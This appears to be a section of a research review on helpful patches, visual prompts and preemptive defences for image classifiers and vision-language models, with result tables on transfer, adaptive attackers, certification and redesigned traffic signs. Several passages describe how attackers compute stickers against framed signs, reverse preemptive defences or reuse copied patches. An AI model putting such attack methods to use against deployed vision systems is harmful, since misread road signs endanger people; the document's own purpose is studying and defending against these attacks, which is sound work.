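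### Frames for vision-language models

The closest evidence on newer models comes from visual prompts, which are computed frames that software adds around an image to improve a model's performance on a task. Every image gets the same frame, whatever its class, so the frame can't reveal the class as a defensive patch can.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Transferability of Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested such frames on six vision-language models. They shrank each picture to 164 by 164 pixels and put a 30-pixel frame around it, so the frame covered nothing. They made frames on MiniGPT-4, on InstructBLIP or on both, using two existing methods and one of their own. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the four models that took no part, which was 87.0% without a frame:

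| Method | Made on MiniGPT-4 | Made on InstructBLIP | Made on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual prompt | 81.1% | 85.6% | 88.5% |
| Improved optimisation | 85.7% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| Transferable visual prompt | 88.9% | 93.5% | 94.2% |

The basic frame made on MiniGPT-4 raised that model's own accuracy from 87.4% to 92.4% but lowered the average accuracy of the other four models by 5.9 points. Defensive patches show the same pattern, but this frame hid no part of the picture, so covering part of it can't be the only reason helpful patterns fail on other models.

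Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to "cross-model feature corruption". When they plotted the internal features of two models that the frame had harmed, pictures of different classes formed separate groups without the frame and ran together with it. Their own method adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$L(\delta) = L_{task}(\delta) + \lambda_1 L_{FCA}(\delta) - \lambda_2 L_{TSE}(\delta)$$

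$L_{FCA}$ is half the squared distance between the source model's features for the picture with the frame and without it. Keeping this distance small prevents the frame from overwhelming the picture's own features. $L_{TSE}$ rewards frames that make the picture better match a written description of it, as measured by CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms. The method nominally uses one source model, but it also depends on CLIP and on VGG-19, which supplies the class prior.

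In every row of the table, frames made on both models did better on unseen models than frames made on either one alone. This is direct evidence that using more than one source model helps a useful pattern transfer. But all six models use the same design of image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, so transfer between them is probably easier than between a VGG and a ResNet, or between the systems of two carmakers.

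The transferable frame also helped under common corruptions. A frame made on MiniGPT-4 raised accuracy on moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures by an average of 2.3 points across all six models, including MiniGPT-4 itself, while the basic frame lowered it by 6.6. But the test used the published CIFAR-10-C pictures, which are already corrupted, so the frame must have been added afterwards and was not corrupted itself.

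*DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) computed a frame that makes vision-language models refuse harmful requests. On its source model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, the frame raised the share of harmful requests resisted in one test from 44.2% with a written safety instruction alone to 84.2%. On DeepSeek-VL, the same frame raised it only from 67.4% to 70.4%. Two other models already resisted more than 96% with the instruction alone, so they had little room to improve. The frame did no harm in this test, but it mainly helped the model it was made for.

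Even edits that a person can understand may suit only one model. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes an automated search for changes to an image, such as dividing it into overlapping pieces, that help a model answer questions about it. The edits found for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely transferred from one model to another. Dividing the image into three pieces helped Claude more than another edit did, but GPT benefited more from the other edit. The models must also differ in which presentation of an image suits them, because these edits don't exploit a network's response to particular pixels.

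### Where the evidence stops

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of a printed helpful patch on a current vision-language model. The visual-prompt studies used models that are at least a generation old, and added the frames to the image files digitally. Getting a frame to work on a new model after printing, at a distance and in varying weather would be harder than anything these studies tested.

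Recent research on patch transfer in robotics is about attacks. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a method for computing an adversarial patch on Fast-WAM, a robot policy (a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements). The patch is a 25-centimetre square in view of two cameras at once, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist. A patch designed to help a robot would have to improve a whole sequence of movements, and there seems to be no published test of such a patch on policies it was not made for.

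Making a patch requires a model's weights, but checking whether it transfers to other models does not. A road authority could photograph signs with and without their patches, in good and bad weather, and ask each carmaker to run the pictures through its model. The authority would have to repeat the check whenever a carmaker changed its model, because a patch that helped the old version might harm the new one.

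## Attackers who know about the defence

Unlike bad weather, an attacker can study a patched sign and design an attack for it. Tests that use attacks computed for unpatched objects don't cover this, so they can make a helpful patch look safer than it is.

### Why surviving a ready-made attack proves little

A model's true accuracy under attack is the share of pictures it labels correctly under every permitted attack. A test can try only a few attacks, so its result is an upper limit on the true accuracy. Suppose a ready-made sticker fools the model on 30 of 100 framed signs, and a sticker computed for the framed signs fools it on 55. The first test gives an accuracy of 70% and the second 45%. The true accuracy is 45% or lower, because another sticker might fool the model on more signs. Several image-cleaning defences lost nearly all their apparent protection when tested with attacks computed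 for them.

If $\delta$ is the helpful frame and $a$ the attacker's sticker, the attack designed against the frame is

$$\max_{a}\; L\big(f((x\oplus\delta)\oplus a),\, y\big)$$

An attacker can run an ordinary attack on a picture of the framed sign without knowing that the frame is a defence. Random resizing and purification interfere with the attacker's gradient, but a printed frame adds no processing step, so the gradient is as accurate as it was for the bare sign and the attack takes no extra skill or computing time.

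### What the patch studies tested

Salman and colleagues tested unadversarial patches against corruptions but not against attacks. In their main experiments on angelic patches, Si and colleagues used frost, other corruptions and geometric changes.

Wang and colleagues tested defensive patches against two attacks, but they don't report recomputing either attack with the frame in place. Yang attacked the redesigned signs with several small adversarial patches at once, which is a sensible response to a defence based on voting. Shua and colleagues went furthest, computing strong attacks on their new signs and retrained models.

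To test a defensive frame fairly, researchers would compute stickers for signs with and without the frame, using the same sticker size and number of optimisation steps, and let the stickers overlap the frame. They would also need realistic pictures, because Hingun found that an attack's success in simple digital simulations did not predict its success under realistic conditions. Hingun also found that patch attacks may be less of a threat than researchers had believed.

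### Moving a picture before the attack

The most direct study of attackers who know about a data-end defence is *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022). In its scenario, a user sends a photograph to a social media site and an attacker alters it on the way. The user acts first, so they can change the photograph slightly to make the attack fail.

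The method depends on the robust region of a classifier $c$, which contains every image whose label stays the same under all changes within the attacker's budget $\epsilon$:

$$R_\epsilon(c) = \{x : c(x') = c(x)\ \text{for all}\ \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon\}$$

The defender looks for an image $x_r$ inside this region that is close to the original $x_o$. In practice, this means solving two nested optimisation problems:

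$$\min_{\|x_r-x_o\|\le\delta}\;\;\max_{\|x_a-x_r\|\le\epsilon} L\big(x_a,\, c(x_o)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the defender's budget, which the experiments set equal to the attacker's. The inner problem finds the worst attack on the current version of the picture, and the outer one moves the picture to make that attack less harmful. The software proceeds as follows:

1. Record the classifier's prediction for the original picture and treat it as the correct label.
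2. Start from the original or from a random point within the defender's budget.
3. Attack the current version several times with projected gradient descent, each time from a different random start.
4. Compute how the average loss on the attacked versions would change if the current version moved.
5. Move the current version a small step to lower that loss, and trim any change that exceeds the defender's budget.
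6. Repeat from step 3, then delete the original and upload the result.

An example with distances along a line shows why this can work. Suppose a picture of a deer lies 3 units from the nearest decision boundary, and the defender and attacker can each move it up to 8 units. Without a defence, the attacker can push it across. If the defender first moves it 8 units away from the boundary, it will be 11 units away, and the attacker can only bring it back to 3. But if the deer region is only 12 units wide, every point in it is within 6 units of a boundary, so the attacker can always push the picture across. Adversarial training widens these regions, so the main experiments used an adversarially trained classifier.

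An unadversarial example lowers the model's loss only on the picture itself, which doesn't guarantee that the model will correctly classify slightly altered versions of it. Later tests by another group suggest that this matters. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that neither method had used, accuracy under attack was 74.0% without a defence, 74.0% with faint unadversarial changes and 82.2% with the method of Moon and colleagues.

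Using the classifier's own prediction in step 1 makes the method practical, because people rarely label their photographs. Anti-adversaries also reinforce the model's prediction, but they do so after the attack, when the prediction may already be wrong. This method uses the prediction for the unattacked picture. If that prediction is wrong, the method protects the wrong label, so it can't correct the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

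### When the attacker knows that the picture has moved

Moon and colleagues tested two attackers, both with full access to the classifier. One doesn't know about the defence and treats the uploaded picture as the original, while the other knows exactly how the defence works. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. The $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each colour value, while the $\ell_2$ budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

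| Images and budget | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware | Defence, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 51.68% | 81.70% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 71.21% | 83.56% | 79.48% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 27.52% | 47.14% | 56.24% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$, 3.0 | 27.58% | 43.32% | 37.49% |

The defence works very well on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The classifier labels 86.72% of pictures correctly without an attack and 81.70% under attack, so nearly all of the correct labels stay correct.

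The aware attacker seems to do worse than the unaware one under $\ell_\infty$, even though anyone who knows about the defence could simply ignore it. This is because the aware attacker must stay within the perturbation budget around the original picture, which the user has deleted, while the unaware attacker must stay within the budget around the uploaded one. If the aware attacker's picture is too far from the original, the defence counts as successful even if the classifier gets the picture wrong.

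An attacker who knows about the defence therefore tries to reconstruct the original picture by running the defence backwards, then attacks the reconstruction. This works well if the defence started from the original picture. When it started from a random point, about 80% of the reconstructions were near the edge of the permitted distance from the original, which left little room for the attack. Under $\ell_\infty$, a single pixel that changes too much disqualifies the whole picture. The attacks exceeded this limit so consistently that accuracy stayed at its unattacked level.

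The 86.72% figure therefore reflects the distance rule more than the strength of the defence. The rule is meant to keep the attack unnoticeable, but people who see the uploaded picture can't compare it with the deleted original. The results for the unaware attacker are probably a better guide to how many pictures would survive faint noise.

### Whether a street sign can hide its original

A road authority can't keep the original sign secret, because standard traffic sign designs are public and anyone can work out what a framed sign looked like before the frame. An attacker with a sticker also has no reason to stay close to the original, because the sticker is visible anyway. They can photograph the framed sign and compute an attack on that picture.

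The wider margin that the defence creates could still benefit an object in the street. But Moon and colleagues measured this margin only against small changes to image files, and they computed the defence on the same classifier. A helpful patch also has to withstand stickers, often on a model that its designer has never seen.

### Protecting pictures for unknown models

In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) present MSPD, a faster defence for pictures that unknown models will process. It uses one model to label the picture and another, the source model, to compute the change. It first moves the picture to lower the source model's loss, as in an unadversarial example. It then computes an attacked version, $x_{adv}$, and moves the picture, $x$, the same distance in the opposite direction, to $2x-x_{adv}$.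 The researchers argue that moving away from errors transfers better than moving towards the right class as one model has learned it.

They tested MSPD on ten CIFAR-10 models that had not contributed to the change. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Defence | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 61.0% |
| Unadversarial changes | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Moon and colleagues | 90.2% | 73.1% |
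| MSPD | 94.2% | 78.3% |

These results are better evidence of transfer than the defensive-patch experiments, because accuracy rose on every unseen model. However, the undefended models had all been adversarially trained, and the researchers state that the method can't protect models that aren't already robust. Clean accuracy probably rose because the change carries a label from a separate, more accurate classifier.

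The choice of source model also mattered. When the source model was adversarially trained, the average similarity between its gradients and those of one target model was 0.49, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With two ordinary source models, the similarity was 0.01 or less, and the defence did not improve clean accuracy. Helpful patches might therefore transfer better if they were made with adversarially trained source models instead of the ordinary networks used in the main defensive-patch tests.

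Wang, Chang and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence. The attacker applies the defence a second time, measures how the picture changes, and subtracts that change from the defended picture:

$$\tilde{x} = x_{def} - \big(\mathrm{Def}(x_{def}) - x_{def}\big)$$

If the second change resembles the first, the result is close to the original. When the attacker had full access to the source model, this attack reduced MSPD's accuracy from 86.3% to 76.2%, compared with 74.0% for the same model with no defence. A two-round version of Moon and colleagues' method fell from 80.5% to 73.6%, losing all its benefit. Attackers who had to guess the source model could not reverse the defence.

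The researchers compare a private source model to a secret key. The comparison holds only if the defender keeps the model private, and the source models in these experiments were public. An attacker could try the reversal with each well-known robust model. An attacker facing a printed patch doesn't need this calculation, because they can see the patch and cover it.

*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (Liang and Pun, 2026) removes the source model and only sharpens the picture. It exaggerates each pixel's difference from the eight surrounding pixels. If a pixel has brightness 0.6 and its neighbours all have 0.5, the differences add up to 0.8. With a sharpening strength of 0.1, the pixel's brightness rises by 0.08 to 0.68.

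They chose sharpening after averaging the attacks computed on ten classifiers. The average attack had a slightly negative similarity to the picture's fine detail, about −0.2, so attacks that work on many models seem to weaken that detail slightly. Sharpening strengthens it in advance.

Sharpening reduced the success rate of attacks computed on other models by an average of 12.7 percentage points. The success rate of attacks aimed at a particular wrong label fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. Accuracy on unattacked pictures changed by only 0.2 points at a strength of 0.1 and 1.5 points at 0.25. Liang and Pun did not test an attacker who first undoes the sharpening, which should be fairly easy to approximate because the filter is public and always the same. The benefit may be smaller for a printed sign, since distance and an imperfect lens blur the fine detail that sharpening adds.

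### Certified objects

A defence that does well in tests can always fail against a new attack, so some researchers look for proofs instead. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Frosio and Kautz, 2023) presents A5, a family of methods that change a picture or object so that software can certify it against every attack up to a given strength.

The software passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single picture. Suppose each colour value may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation might show that the correct class's score stays between 4 and 7 and the rival's between 1 and 3. In the worst case, the correct class leads by 1, so no permitted attack can change the label. If the rival's range were 1 to 5, the worst-case lead would be −1 and the software could not issue a certificate. An attack might still be impossible, because the calculated ranges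 are often wider than the true ones.

A5 adjusts the picture or object to increase this guaranteed lead. Frosio and Kautz applied it to the shapes of 62 printed characters. They simulated scanning with random rotation, shifts, changes of perspective, noise, blur and colour changes, and used an attack budget of 0.1. An error counts as certified here when the software can't rule out a successful attack:

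| Characters and classifier | Error without attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary characters, ordinary classifier | 0.89% | 100.00% |
| Ordinary characters, robust classifier | 3.85% | 13.85% |
| New characters, same robust classifier | 3.08% | 11.84% |
| New characters, classifier trained with them | 0.73% | 4.20% |

Changing only the characters reduced the certified error by 2 percentage points. Training the classifier at the same time reduced the error by another 7.6 points and made the classifier slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on unattacked scans. An authority that can change road signs but can't retrain the classifiers in cars would get only the smaller improvement.

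The certificate covers changes made to the image file after the camera captures it. Frosio and Kautz did not test physical attacks such as stickers, which can change a few pixels by far more than 0.1. Each certificate applies to one classifier and one picture, so a certified scan of a letter doesn't guarantee anything about the next scan. Frosio and Kautz left open whether the protection transfers to other classifiers. Wang, Chang and colleagues later tried A5 with a budget of 8/255 on one of their CIFAR-10 models and found no benefit. Accuracy under attack was 73.7% with A5 and 74.0% without it.

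Moon and colleagues instead obtained certificates through randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's most common answer. The more consistent the answers are, the larger the change that provably can't alter the result. Modifying the pictures in advance raised certified accuracy from 55.58% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.68% to 27.89% on ImageNet. These certificates also cover only small changes spread over the image, not stickers.

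### Redesigned traffic signs under strong attack

In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), Shua and colleagues gave attackers full access to the retrained models. For faint noise, they used AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. For stickers, they compared several attacks and kept the strongest, which places four small squares where they do the most damage and then optimises their colours. The stickers cover about 5% of the picture.

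The researchers ran the redesign separately for different types of network. All the models in the table had been through adversarial training:

| Attack and network | Original signs | Redesigned signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, ResNet | 49.25% | 74.43% |
| Faint noise, MobileNet | 28.09% | 60.58% |
| Faint noise, VGG | 48.55% | 73.88% |
| Stickers, ResNet | 67.53% | 83.86% |
| Stickers, MobileNet | 45.28% | 69.86% |

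These are the strongest results for changing an object to resist deliberate attacks, because the attackers took the new design into account. Stickers still caused the better network to misread about one sign in six.

The new designs don't depend on the exact model used to create them. When Shua and colleagues trained new models from scratch on the finished designs, accuracy under attack with faint noise stayed within about 3 percentage points of the original model's. For stickers, the results varied more while only some of the signs had been redesigned, but the difference was 1.66 points once all seven had new designs. A carmaker could therefore train its own model on a published standard without repeating the design process.

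They also tried to prove that the remaining pictures were safe. For the ResNet model, the verification software found no successful attack that AutoAttack had missed, but it couldn't certify any picture as safe, even with ten minutes for each. For the VGG model, it ran out of memory. The accuracies in the table are therefore still upper limits.

The attacks were all digital. The researchers expect printed stickers to do less damage because printing and photography introduce errors. They optimised one set of signs and models against faint noise and another against stickers, but a real car would need a single model that resists both. They say the approach is not yet ready for roads, partly because they redesigned only seven of the 43 or more classes of sign.

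### Turning a helpful patch against the model

A helpful patch draws a model towards one class, so on the wrong object it draws the model towards a wrong answer, as the CIFAR-10 test with mismatched patches showed. Anyone can photograph a patched sign and print a copy for use on a different object, without access to a model or any knowledge of optimisation.

A copied defensive frame could be more dangerous than a copied unadversarial patch, because its makers first train it to work without an object. The risk increases if the frame transfers better between models. If a frame helps every manufacturer's cars recognise a stop sign, a copy on another sign may push all of those cars towards "stop". Skilled attackers can already compute their own stickers, so the main danger is that a public set of effective patterns would let people without those skills carry out such attacks.

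Removing or covering a patch is even easier. If the model has not changed, removing the patch only returns the sign to its unprotected state. A torn or partly covered frame might make the sign harder to recognise than no frame would, but the main defensive-patch experiments don't test this. Redesigned signs have nothing to peel off, but a model trained only on the new designs might misread an old sign that is still in use or that someone has put back.

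### Authentication and cross-checks

A recognition model can't verify that an authorised person attached a patch. A digital signature can help, because it is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. A road authority could print one on each sign in a pattern that only a special camera can see. The car would then compare the code with its model's reading of the sign and warn the driver if they don't match.

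Someone could still copy a sign together with its code. The digitally signed data would have to include the sign's location and direction so that a copy on another road would fail the check. The car would also need a rule for signs with missing or dirty codes. If it ignored them, an attacker could disable a stop sign by putting a little paint over the code.

Other information can reveal a misread sign without changing the sign. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, suggests combining the visual classifier with the GPS locations of signs or a separate detector for red octagons. *Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks* (Barncard, 2020) similarly describes combining several senses so that a machine can detect when one has been fooled.

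If the camera misreads 5% of signs, the map is wrong about 2%, and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.1% of signs. But the camera may misread a sign under attack every time, and the protection then depends entirely on the map. The car must also decide which source to use when they disagree. The map may lack a temporary speed limit at roadworks, for example, and relying on it there would be a mistake.

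### Why the model matters too

For faint changes to a picture, adversarial training is almost a requirement, though it is often described as an optional addition to a data-end defence. Frosio and Kautz tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an attack budget of 0.1. With an ordinary classifier, even their largest defensive change reduced the error under attack only from 89.0% to 85.9%. With a classifier trained to resist such attacks, the same change reduced it from 2.0% to 0.5%.

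Training can also make the defence more effective. Moon and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that they had first moved towards the correct class and then attacked. The original pictures could stay near a decision boundary as long as the moved versions withstood the attack. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.72% to 88.54% on unattacked pictures and from 81.70% to 82.88% against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker who didn't know about the defence.

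Visible patches depend less on a robust model, since defensive patches helped ordinary networks too. It is still unknown whether adversarial training would protect a framed sign from a sticker designed for it. Researchers could test this by training models on framed signs with stickers computed for those signs.
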